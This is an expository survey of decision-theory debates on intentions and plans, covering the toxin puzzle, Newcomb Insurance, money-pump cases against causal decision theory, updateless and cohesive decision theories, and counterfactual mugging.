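Levy thinks that Gauthier's argument fails even for the toxin. The argument relies on what he calls the "Rational Action Principle", which says that if it is rational to intend to do something in certain circumstances, and those circumstances arise, then it is rational to do it. Normally an intention is rational because the act is, but on this principle the act is rational because the intention is. That looks strange in the toxin puzzle. Intending to drink won her the money, and drinking wins her nothing, so her reason for intending to drink doesn't seem to be a reason for drinking.

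Levy argues that even if her intention was a promise to herself, she made it only to get rich, and by noon it has served its purpose. Nobody is hurt if she breaks it, so at most she has a practical obligation to herself, which her interest in avoiding a day of pain outweighs. Kavka allows that a promise to herself might work if she were one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. But a person like that has a forward-looking reason to drink, since she would lose some of her pride if she didn't.

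The other defence is Gauthier's, which compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither, but intending to drink, taking the money and then changing one's mind would be better still. Gauthier answers, much as Kavka did, that nobody can choose that last course as a whole. Levy objects that Gauthier judges a course of action by comparing its results with those of the alternative course. To be consistent, he should judge acts the same way, and drinking has worse results than not drinking. Levy concludes that the best course of action might include an irrational act.

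Levy says that Gauthier gives no explicit argument for treating courses and acts differently. This seems a little unfair, because *Assure and Threaten* does give a reason. A way of deliberating has effects that no single act has, such as allowing the farmer to give his assurance well before he has to return any help. Gauthier also rejects an analogy with belief that would support Levy's position. A belief can be useful and false, because what makes it true is independent of how anyone arrived at it. If acts had a similarly independent standard of success, a useful way of deliberating could still recommend the wrong act. Gauthier denies that they do. He thinks an act's rationality depends on the way of deliberating that supports it, and that the right way of deliberating depends on what serves the agent's aims.

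Levy can reply that the results of an act are just such a standard. Gauthier accepts that this position is consistent, and says only that a less self-defeating account is better. Levy isn't troubled by self-defeat, since he thinks it can sometimes be rational to make oneself irrational. Both then have little to appeal to besides the examples, and people's intuitions about those differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is widely agreed that the self-torturer should stop, but not that anyone should drink the toxin. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) also criticizes Gauthier's and McClennen's attempts to connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it.

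The philosopher Brian Hedden claims more generally that rationality concerns only a person at a single moment. If he is right, what the agent ought to do at noon depends on her state of mind at noon, and her decision the night before matters only through its effect on that state. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* describes a similar worry that Gauthier's agent is at the mercy of the "dead hand of the past".

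A defender of plans can point out that the intention is often one of those traces, since at noon she may still intend to drink, and that is part of her present state of mind. But if merely having an intention gave her a reason to act on it, she could give herself a reason to do any foolish thing by intending it, a problem philosophers call "bootstrapping". Other traces are less controversial. Someone may have bought a ticket that she can't return, or remember that she thought the matter through yesterday when she was less tired. Hedden can count all of these, but the toxin puzzle has none of them. Gauthier avoids bootstrapping by giving weight to an intention only if the agent has gained by forming it. By noon, though, that gain is in the past, and if Hedden is right, it can't give her a reason to drink.

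### Where does the disagreement appear in a graph?

Van Hees and Roy ask whether standard decision theory can represent these cases. They consider an ideal agent who can work out every plan in advance and never makes mistakes. Her intentions are usually just her plans, and their only extra use is to break ties between equally good plans. The difficulty arises when intentions have "autonomous consequences", meaning effects that don't depend on the intended act.

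Van Hees and Roy take their first example from Bratman. Two wartime pilots each drop bombs that kill the children in a school. One wanted to kill them, to terrorize the population. The other was aiming at the munitions plant next door and knew that the school would be destroyed too. Only the first is likely to face prosecution for a war crime, but the two pilots look the same in a model whose only options are to bomb or not to bomb. Van Hees and Roy add a branch in which the school is empty. The second pilot would still drop his bombs there, and the first wouldn't. They then let the payoff depend on the pilot's whole plan as well as on what he actually does.

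This isn't enough for the toxin puzzle, in which the agent must first form the intention. So van Hees and Roy treat forming it as a move of its own, which gives three possible paths:

- She doesn't form the intention, and gets neither the money nor the sickness.
- She forms it and drinks, and gets both.
- She forms it and doesn't drink, and gets only the money.

She should plan to take the third path, because it has the highest value. But if she plans to form an intention to do something, she must also plan to do it, and this rules out the third path. Van Hees and Roy prove that these two requirements also conflict in cases that don't involve toxins. Whenever an agent can form an intention to do one thing and later choose between that and something else, there are payoffs for which no set of intentions meets all the requirements van Hees and Roy set. They conclude that the standard theory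 must be extended to account for cases like this.

Spohn's early graph extends the theory differently and avoids the conflict. In it, one decision causes both the reading and the act, so there is no separate option of deciding to drink and then choosing not to. With only the first two paths left, deciding to drink is clearly better. The structure of Spohn's graph already includes the requirement that van Hees and Roy impose on the agent's intentions.

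Philosophers who think that she has a real choice at noon would draw something else:

- evening state of mind → cerebroscope reading → reward
- noon decision → drinking → how she feels

The evening state of mind doesn't directly cause an act here, so by Spohn's definition it is only an event that the cerebroscope detects, not a decision.

If Hedden is right, the noon decision should always be judged on its own, whatever the agent decided the night before. Levy can agree that the evening state of mind is worth having for its effects and still judge the act by the second line alone. Bratman could accept a single early decision for the trip to Paris or the self-torturer's stopping point, but he has no reason to accept one for the toxin. A resolution in Holton's sense fits the early graph as long as the agent does not reconsider it.

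Gauthier's view is the hardest to draw as a causal graph. His agent can think again at noon, so she has a noon decision, but her evening commitment limits what she may rationally choose. An arrow from the evening decision to the noon decision would show only that one influences the other, while Gauthier claims that the first gives her a *reason*. His revised view also lets her abandon some commitments for reasons she could foresee, which Spohn's account of deciding doesn't easily allow. The farmer with the lane knows when he makes his threat that it may fail. If he expects to reconsider when it does, then by Spohn's standard he hasn't decided to carry it out. If he has decided, he must let the lane go to ruin.

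## Can a causal decision theorist plan consistently without a binding device?

A causal decision theorist who hears about Newcomb's problem in advance can foresee that she will take both boxes, and that the predictor will probably foresee this too. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a contract that forces her to take only one, provided it takes effect before the prediction. After the prediction, the contract could only cost her the $1,000 in the clear box.

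An agent who could decide early and stick to her decision could expect $990,000 without paying anyone. The causal decision theorist can blame her extra expense on the prediction, which happens between signing and choosing and changes what she can affect. Her critics have therefore looked for cases in which no such event happens between choices.

### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, distinguishes two ways in which a plan can be rational:

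- A plan is *rationally choosable* if the agent could rationally pick it in a single choice among all the plans, sure that she would follow it.
- A plan is *rationally implementable* if, at each point where she has to act, she could rationally do what the plan prescribes.

Dynamic consistency then means that a plan is choosable if and only if it is implementable. An agent who could choose a plan but not implement it would recognize a good strategy but be unable to follow it rationally. She would also be inconsistent if she could implement a plan she could not choose, because each step would make sense but together they would form a strategy she would reject.

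Schwarz doesn't expect the two to match in every case, but he thinks one might expect it if the agent's basic desires stay the same, she updates her beliefs on her evidence in the standard way, and she knows she will choose rationally at every step. Odysseus doesn't meet these conditions because the song changes what he wants. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, devised a case that seems to meet all of them.

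### Newcomb Insurance

In Ahmed's case, the clear box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. She is almost certain that the prediction is right. After she has chosen, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. If she bets that the prediction was accurate, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was inaccurate, she wins $75 or loses $25. Her total payoffs are:

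| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose she is sophisticated and works backwards from the bet. By then she will have made her choice, and since she trusts the predictor, she will bet "accurate". Given that bet, if she thinks the predictor expected one box, taking one gets her $125 and taking both gets her $25. If she thinks the predictor expected two, taking both gets her $25 and taking one loses her $75. So whichever choice she is confident she will make also looks best to her, and she can rationally take one box or both.

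In either case she follows a plan that a causal decision theorist should reject. Taking one box and betting "accurate" pays $50 less in both columns than taking both and betting "inaccurate", and taking both and betting "accurate" pays $50 less in both columns than taking one and betting "inaccurate". If she had to settle everything in a single choice, she would not pick a plan that included betting "accurate". But when the time comes to bet, she bets "accurate", even though her desires are the same and she has learned nothing surprising.

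The agent cannot choose any of the four plans. If she settles on taking one box and betting "inaccurate", she becomes confident that the predictor expected one box, and then taking both would pay $175. If she switches to taking both, she becomes confident that the predictor expected that, and taking one looks better again. Schwarz concludes that she can only remain undecided. She can implement some of the plans, but since she cannot choose any of them, Newcomb Insurance gives no example of a plan that she can choose but not implement.

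### What a coin adds

Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, produces a failure in the other direction by letting her toss a fair coin to decide which boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it, but not how it will land. This adds two plans:

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin, bet "accurate" | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
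| Toss the coin, bet "inaccurate" | $125 on average | $25 on average |

Tossing the coin and betting "inaccurate" is now choosable. If she intends to do this, she should think each prediction equally likely, which makes the plan worth $75. No other plan looks better to her given those beliefs. Taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate", for example, would pay $175 or lose $25, which also averages $75.

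When she makes the choices one at a time, three options at the boxes are *stable*, meaning that each still looks best once she is confident that she will take it:

- Take one box and later bet "accurate", for $125
- Toss the coin and later bet "inaccurate", for $75
- Take both boxes and later bet "accurate", for $25

Causal decision theorists disagree about what to do when several options are stable. A *permissive* theory allows any of them, so the agent may toss the coin and carry out the plan. Schwarz prefers a *best-equilibrium* theory, which allows only the stable option with the highest expected payoff. On his view, she should take one box and then bet "accurate". She would therefore depart from the plan at the first step, before reaching the bet.

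She gets $50 more than she would by following the only plan she could have chosen. Schwarz points out that if she could bind her later choice when she reached the boxes, she shouldn't. An agent who controls both choices at once can't rationally intend to take one box, because she would see that taking both and betting "inaccurate" pays more. The predictor knows this, so the opaque box has only an even chance of being full. An agent who can't control her later bet can sincerely intend to take one box, and finds $100 in it.

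The permissive theory is consistent in that it lets her keep to a plan that she could have chosen, but it also lets her take both boxes and collect only $25. It does worse in Psycho Insurance, another of Ahmed's cases that Schwarz discusses, where it permits a sure loss. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if the predictor expected her to press it and earns her $1 if not. She can then bet that the prediction was accurate, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it was not. If she presses and bets, she loses $0.50 whatever the predictor expected. Pressing is nevertheless stable if she expects to bet afterwards, because once she is confident that the predictor expected her to press, she expects to lose $1.50 by not pressing and then betting. The best-equilibrium theory avoids the loss, since not pressing and then betting is also stable and pays $0.50.

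But the best-equilibrium theory can make an agent abandon a plan halfway. In Schwarz's "Two Buttons", she may press one button and then another. If the predictor expected her to press only the first button, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If the predictor expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. If she makes a single choice at the start, only pressing both is stable. If she planned to press just the first, for instance, she would expect the $15 prize to be available and would rather press neither. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer get the $15. Not pressing the second is now stable, and it pays $12 instead of $10, so she drops her plan to press both.

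### Does the mismatch show that she has made a mistake?

Schwarz thinks not. A causal decision theorist tries to make the best of the choice in front of her, and when she faces the boxes she can't also choose how to bet. She should treat her later acts as she would treat another person's. When two people in a prisoner's dilemma each look after themselves, both can see that they would have done better by cooperating. That doesn't mean either chose wrongly, since neither could choose for both.

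This also answers the objection that she will regret taking one box. If she had taken both, she would still have trusted the predictor and bet "accurate", and she would have made $25. She would not have made the $175 she may now wish for, because that requires taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate".

The comparison with another person is accurate about what the agent can control at each moment, but it fits less well when her desires never change. Two prisoners end up in trouble because they have different interests, whereas the agent at the boxes and the agent at the bet want the same money for the same person. Spohn objects to dividing a person into stages with interests of their own, so he would presumably resist the comparison even here.

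Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, draws the opposite conclusion from such cases. When choosing an act, a causal decision theorist ignores what it indicates about anything it doesn't cause, but once she has acted, she uses that information in her next decision. Ahmed argues that this lets someone construct a series of choices in which she is guaranteed to lose, and that causal decision theory is therefore wrong. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, and that connections visible to any observer disappear or stop mattering from that perspective.

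Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) report in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that the philosopher James Joyce defends the causal theory's record in Newcomb's original problem by arguing that a two-boxer, unlike a one-boxer, makes the best of her situation, given what is already in the box. They also cite him in connection with the advice to commit to one-boxing before the prediction, even at a cost. The two pieces of advice are consistent because a commitment can affect what is in the box only if it is made before the prediction. The causal theorist's choices in Newcomb Insurance are harder to defend in this way, because the predictor has finished before she makes either of them.

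### Causal and evidential planning over many steps

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extend the two theories to agents who act, observe the result, and act again. They have in mind artificial agents, whose source code a predictor might be able to read. In their model, a hidden state of the world can influence both the agent's actions and her observations. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full.

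All their theories calculate the value of an act *a*, after a history *h* of earlier acts and observations, in the same way:

V(*h*, *a*) = Σ P(*e* | …) × [*u*(*e*) + V(*h*, *a*, *e*)]

Here *e* is what the agent might observe next, *u*(*e*) is how good that is in itself, and V(*h*, *a*, *e*) is the value of carrying on from there with the rest of her policy. The sum runs over every possible *e*. The theories differ in what they put after the bar:

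- The *action-evidential* theory uses *h* and *a*. She treats her next act as evidence about the hidden state.
- The *policy-evidential* theory uses *h*, *a* and everything her policy would have her do later. She treats her whole policy as evidence.
- The *causal* theory uses *h* and *do*(*a*). Her past acts are evidence, but the act she is considering is not.

The two evidential theories can disagree. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent who may have a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. She can pay a doctor to remove it or stay at home, where she might meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent knows that she wouldn't stroke the kitten, takes this as a sign that she is healthy, and stays at home. She values that policy at about −3.5 and going to the doctor at −4. An action-evidential agent doesn't take it as a sign until she meets a kitten. She values staying at home at about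 −4.3, so she goes to the doctor.

For a causal agent, evaluating a policy is equivalent to evaluating an act. Everitt and colleagues prove that the probability of the next observation is the same whether the agent intervenes on her next act alone or on every act her policy prescribes. This is because an intervention gives her no evidence about the hidden state, and her later acts can't affect that observation.

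This result depends on how their model defines a policy, which is as a rule that assigns a next act to each history of acts and observations. The model has no variable for the agent's adopting a policy, so adopting one can't influence a predictor. Spohn's early decision can influence a predictor, so the proof doesn't apply to it and doesn't rule out a causal benefit from planning ahead.

Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be the best one at every point the agent could reach, so none of their agents ever adopts a plan that she will later abandon. In this sense a causal agent can be perfectly consistent without a binding device. What she can't do is get the results of one. Their "Newcomb with Precommitment" offers her a contract before the prediction. Signing costs $300,000, and if she then takes both boxes she must pay another $2,000, which is more than the $1,000 in the clear box.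 The predictor will expect anyone who signs to take one box. With a 99% predictor, the policies have these values:

| Policy | Both evidential theories | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The evidential agents refuse the contract and take one box without it. The causal agent signs it and takes one box, which leaves her with $290,000 less than the evidential agents can expect.

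The $501,000 she expects from refusing the contract is strangely high. She gives the opaque box a 50% chance of being full and doesn't change that probability when she considers taking both boxes later, so she would pay at most $499,000 for the contract. But Everitt and colleagues also say that she knows she favours taking both. If she knows that, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, refusing is worth only $11,000, and she should be willing to pay up to $989,000. (This is $10,000 more than the earlier price because their contract makes the million certain.) At a price of $600,000, their causal agent would turn the contract down and could then expect to leave with $11,000. So even the value of a binding device depends on whether she treats her own future acts as facts to be predicted or as interventions.

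### Paying to avoid her own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer's causal agent treats her future acts as facts to be predicted, and this gets her into a different kind of trouble.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. He has already put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy. His predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box she buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, and she loses $0.25 on average. But a causal decision theorist reasons that her choice can't affect the contents, and she knows that at least one box is full. She must therefore give one of them at least a 50% chance of being full, so she expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, or $0.50, by buying it. She buys it, and once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

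In the sequential version, the seller makes his prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel the sale if she pays him $0.20. She knows that if she refuses, she will buy a box on Tuesday, and she expects that box to lose her $0.25. So she pays. She has lost $0.20 for certain, although she could have kept her money by refusing both the Monday offer and the boxes. A set of deals that guarantees someone a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

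One defence is that the seller couldn't predict a causal decision theorist well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs to do only slightly better than guessing, because he can adjust the sum in the boxes. A buyer who picked a box with an unpredictable coin could expect to gain $0.50, but the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever he predicted that she would use the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it unsatisfactory to say that a computer program whose code the seller has read can't follow causal decision theory.

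Another defence is based on Newcomb's problem, where nobody thinks it absurd for an agent to want one thing before the prediction and another after it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this. The agent loses causal control over the box when the predictor examines her, which explains why her advice to herself changes. No such loss occurs between Monday and Tuesday, because the prediction was already over on Sunday. On both days she wants the same thing and has the same information about the boxes. The only change is that she sees the purchase on Monday as something she will do and on Tuesday as something she is choosing.

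Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a similar problem with three boxes, A, B and C. The agent picks one and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle, with A following C. A reliable predictor has already predicted which box she will end up with, left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill for $100 in the third. Suppose she picks A and then considers exchanging it for B. If the predictor expected her to keep A, then A is empty and B holds $100. If the predictor expected her to exchange it, then A holds the bill and B is empty. B is worth $100 more than A in both cases, so she pays the $60 and gets an empty box. The same reasoning applies whichever box she picks first.

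Gallow urges caution about treating this as a refutation. He argues that causal decision theorists can avoid the inconsistency with a better account of when one decision counts as part of a larger one. In the comments on his post, Schwarz replied to the example that keeping the first box is right if the predictor can't foresee how the agent's indecision will end. He agreed that she has to switch if the predictor can foresee it, and called the case "still worrying".

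Other decision theorists may have this trouble too. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a case of choice over time in which an evidential decision theorist predictably does worse than a causal one. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions behind these charges of inconsistency lead to a similar result for every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates. That would weaken the argument for abandoning causal decision theory in particular, but the buyer would still lose $0.20.

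### Would it help to evaluate whole plans?

The buyer pays on Monday because she treats a future purchase differently from a present one. On Monday, she treats buying a box on Tuesday as evidence that the seller predicted it, but when Tuesday comes she no longer does. A *plan-based* causal decision theory removes this difference by having her treat later acts, like present ones, as interventions that give her no evidence about the prediction.

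She then refuses to pay the $0.20, since refusing both offers is better than paying, whatever the seller predicted. But buying whichever box seems more likely to be full looks even better to her. She values this plan at $0.50 or more, while an observer would expect her to lose $0.25 on average, which is worse than the certain loss of $0.20 she declined. The causal agent that Everitt and colleagues describe would do the same, because she too leaves her future acts out of her evidence.

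In Newcomb Insurance, judging all the acts alike doesn't even give a causal decision theorist a plan that she will keep. Suppose she is confident that she will take one box. The best plan is then to take both and bet "inaccurate", for $175. But once she has taken both, she has reason to think that the predictor expected it, so she prefers to bet "accurate". Schwarz notes more generally that in such cases a plan can have the highest causal expected utility only while she believes that she won't follow it.

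To be consistent, then, she must also keep to the plan after her beliefs change. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a theory of this kind, which they call "policy-CDT". A policy-CDT agent does on Tuesday whatever she would have committed to on Monday if she had been able to. This resembles resolute choice. Policy-CDT prevents the certain loss, but it doesn't help with the single sale, where she has no earlier decision to follow.

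Policy-CDT also makes an agent's choices depend on trivial things. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If policy-CDT means following the plan she would have committed to before her first decision, she should take one box, because a commitment on Thursday could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision is on Saturday, and she should take both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer also ask what happens if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and beliefs, receives Monday's offer instead of him. They don't see how policy-CDT should handle this, since the plan would have to cover two people.

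The peppermint case shows how policy-CDT differs from Spohn's theory. A policy-CDT agent takes one box because she *would* have committed herself on Thursday, whether or not she thought about it. In Spohn's early graph, she must actually have decided before the scan, and the peppermint is irrelevant.

### What an earlier decision would change

Moving a single decision to a time before the prediction gives a better result in several of these cases. Assume that the decision governs every later act, that the predictor responds to it with the stated accuracy, and that the agent does what she decided. She can then count the effects of each decision on the prediction:

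| Case | Choosing after the prediction | Best early decision | What she could still gain by departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | Take one box: $990,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb Insurance | $125 or $25 | Take one box, bet "accurate": $125 | Nothing at either step |
| Two boxes for sale, with the Monday offer | −$0.20 | Refuse everything: $0 | More than $1.60 |
| Gallow's three boxes | −$60 | Keep the first box: $0 | $40 |

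In Newcomb Insurance, the early decision removes the conflict. Taking one box and betting "accurate" is the best plan when the agent can still influence the prediction. The coin doesn't change this, since an early decision to toss it would be worth only $75. Schwarz also recommends these acts when she makes the choices one at a time. When she chooses how many boxes to take, she expects to bet "accurate", so taking both would cost her $100, and when she bets, she has every reason to trust the predictor. The conflict arose only because the hypothetical choice among plans came after the prediction, when she could imagine changing her acts without changing what the predictor expected.

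The other three cases are more like the toxin puzzle because the early decision creates the temptation to abandon it. If the buyer decided before Sunday to buy nothing, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw this and filled both boxes. By Tuesday, the more promising box is at least 87.5% likely to contain $3, so buying it for $1 has an expected profit of more than $1.60. An ordinary causal decision theorist would buy it. She would have known this on Saturday, so she couldn't have expected to keep a decision to buy nothing, and by Spohn's standard she wouldn't have made one.

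Oesterheld and Conitzer list Spohn among the theorists who would decline the boxes, but his theory implies this only if the buyer decides before the seller makes his prediction. If she first hears of the boxes on Monday, her decision can no longer affect the prediction he made on Sunday. Spohn's late graph then applies, and she buys a box.

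## What changes when the plan comes before an observation?

A decision to take one box, or to refuse everything a seller offers, settles only a single act. That is enough if the agent will learn nothing relevant before she acts. Otherwise she needs a policy, which specifies how her act should depend on what she learns.

### Newcomb's problem with glass boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, have the predictor consider one question: if she saw that the box was full, would she leave the $1,000 behind? It puts the million in if it expects that she would, and it is right 99% of the time. She might see two things and do two things, so she has four possible policies:

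| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

Under the first policy, she gets the million 99% of the time, and when the predictor makes a mistake she still gets the $1,000. The second row, taking one box whatever she sees, earns her $10 less on average because she leaves the $1,000 behind even when the other box is empty. Spohn's early graph has a single decision and doesn't let what she sees influence what she does, so it can represent only the second and third rows.

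To follow the first policy, she may have to turn down $1,000 while looking at a million that is certainly hers. A causal decision theorist won't do this. An evidential decision theorist takes one box in the original problem, but she won't do it here either, because once she can see the money, her act is no longer evidence about it. The predictor foresees this, so both of them usually find the box empty and can expect $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, before the prediction, either would accept a binding commitment to take one box on seeing it full, which would raise her expected payoff to $990,010.

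Whether the predictor can be 99% accurate depends on exactly what it predicts. If it predicted only whether she would take one box, an agent who takes one box when it is empty and both when it is full would make every prediction wrong. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) excludes such agents from the game. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by having the predictor consider only what she would do on seeing the million, which it can predict correctly whatever her policy is.

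A case known as Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. In the version in Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, the agent is dying of thirst in the desert and has no money with her. A near-perfect judge of people will drive her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they get there, and he has no way to make her pay. Suppose that staying alive is worth $1,000,000 to her and that he is right 99% of the time. Then her policies are worth:

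- Paying on arrival: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- Not paying on arrival: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Arriving in the city is her observation, equivalent to seeing the million. By the time she reaches the cash machine, she is safe whether or not she pays, so paying only costs her $1,000.

### A causal graph with a variable for the policy

MacDermott and colleagues represent these problems with what they call mechanised causal graphs. Each ordinary variable in such a graph has a companion variable that fixes how it responds to its direct causes. The companion of the act is the agent's decision rule, which in a problem with one choice is the same as her policy. Leaving out the other companions, the arrows for the glass boxes are:

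- policy → act → money
- policy → prediction → money
- prediction → act

The last arrow is there because she sees the result of the prediction before she acts. If the prediction also depended on the act, the arrows would form a loop. Making the prediction depend on the policy instead avoids the loop.

Suppose she is looking at a full box. She could use the graph to compare her options in three ways:

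- She can *intervene on the act, given that the box is full*. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. This is ordinary causal decision theory.
- She can *intervene on the policy, given that the box is full*. The figures are the same, because she holds the contents fixed whichever policy she considers.
- She can *intervene on the policy without using what she has seen*. Her policy can now influence the prediction, so taking one box on seeing the million is worth $990,010, and taking both is worth $11,000.

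So to match what she would have committed herself to, she must both choose a policy instead of an act and stop using her observation to compare the policies. If she set the observation aside but still chose an act, she would be back in the original problem with the opaque box, where a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if it makes both changes. ("Updating" usually means revising one's probabilities on learning something.) The name is a little misleading, because an updateless agent knows what is in the boxes and may act differently depending on what she sees. But she ranks her policies by the beliefs she had before she looked. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a reply to Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, saying that such an agent doesn't need to avoid information because she reacts to it as her past self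 would have wanted.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, is updateless in this sense, but it also uses an unusual notion of causation. According to MacDermott and colleagues, only the updatelessness matters for the glass boxes, so an updateless causal decision theorist would also take one box. The notion of causation matters when, for example, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against another program with identical source code. An updateless causal agent defects, because intervening on its own policy leaves its twin's policy unchanged. A functional decision theorist cooperates, because it treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own.

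The policy in these graphs is closer to a disposition than to one of Spohn's decisions, since the agent need not have decided on it. MacDermott and colleagues can therefore say that someone who acts as she would have committed to act gets the same results as someone who did commit. The predictor will probably have recognized what kind of person she is.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the desert and in front of the full glass box, the agent who keeps to her policy already has her reward. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which she never receives one. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks her for $100.

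Before the toss, her policies are worth:

- Paying on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refusing on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

After the coin has landed tails, her acts are worth:

- Paying: −$100
- Refusing: $0

This conflict arises even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. With these sums, paying is the better policy whenever Omega predicts her correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

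If she had known about the game before the toss, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 for refusing to pay. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that she first hears of the game after the toss. She will never meet Omega again, so she can't gain by earning a reputation for paying. He also supposes that the coin landed tails in almost every parallel world, so she can't take comfort in a luckier version of herself.

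Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay, since they know the coin landed tails and nothing they do will bring them the $10,000. Gauthier's revised rule also excuses the agent from paying, as it excuses the unlucky farmer, unless paying is part of a wider policy that has left the agent better off.

One of Nesov's readers offered a more everyday case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. The agent is out, so her neighbour Bob buys a ticket for her. It loses, and Bob asks her for his $100. Some readers thought she owed it to him. Others answered that she has a continuing friendship with Bob to consider, and that the story doesn't make her winnings depend on whether she would have paid for a losing ticket. If the case matched Nesov's in those two respects, it would be much less obvious that she should pay.

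The case for choosing the policy first is stronger in a symmetrical version of Omega's game. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to leave with $9,900, and someone who always refuses is certain to leave with nothing. But once the coin has landed, a causal decision theorist refuses, because paying now has no effect on what she would have done in the other case. Choosing after the observation therefore leaves her worse off however the coin lands. In Nesov's original game, it leaves her worse off only on average, and saves her $100 on tails.

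### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham proposes a general rule for these cases, which he reaches by criticizing a defence of the standard theories by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Eve values the whole apple at 1 and each piece in proportion to its size. But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and she values expulsion at −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

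Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that binding is useful, not that the standard theories are wrong. Meacham replies that Eve can't bind herself, so they have shown only that she would be fine in a different situation, where she could. Their defence would be reasonable if every theory led to the same disaster without binding, but his *cohesive decision theory* doesn't. It tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the start if she had been able to.

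In Meacham's version, a strategy *S* specifies an act for every decision problem the agent could ever face. She values it as follows:

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*)

The sum runs over all the ways *w* the world might be. *ic*(*w* : *S*) is the probability she initially gives *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*, and *iu*(*w*) is how much she initially values *w*. She finds the best strategy and does what it prescribes for the problem in front of her. The supposition can be evidential or causal, so the theory has an evidential version and a causal version.

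Meacham stresses that this agent needs no willpower or foresight and doesn't need to have made a plan, which separates his theory from those of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen. In counterfactual mugging, it matters whether she must actually have planned to pay:

| How she chooses | If she knew the terms before the toss | If she first hears of them after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | Refuses | Refuses |
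| Resolute choice | Pays, because she planned to | Refuses, since she has no plan to keep |
| Updateless or cohesive choice | Pays | Pays |

The last row assumes that she initially believes the coin is fair and gives little weight to other predictors who might punish her for paying.

Schmied suggests that people can turn a hypothetical plan into a real one by deciding now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to. This "great commitment" would help Spohn, whose agent is supposed to have been committed to one box before hearing of the problem. Someone who made the great commitment last year made a decision that covers the boxes, even though she had never thought about them. But the commitment helps only those who have made it, and they still have to work out what it requires.

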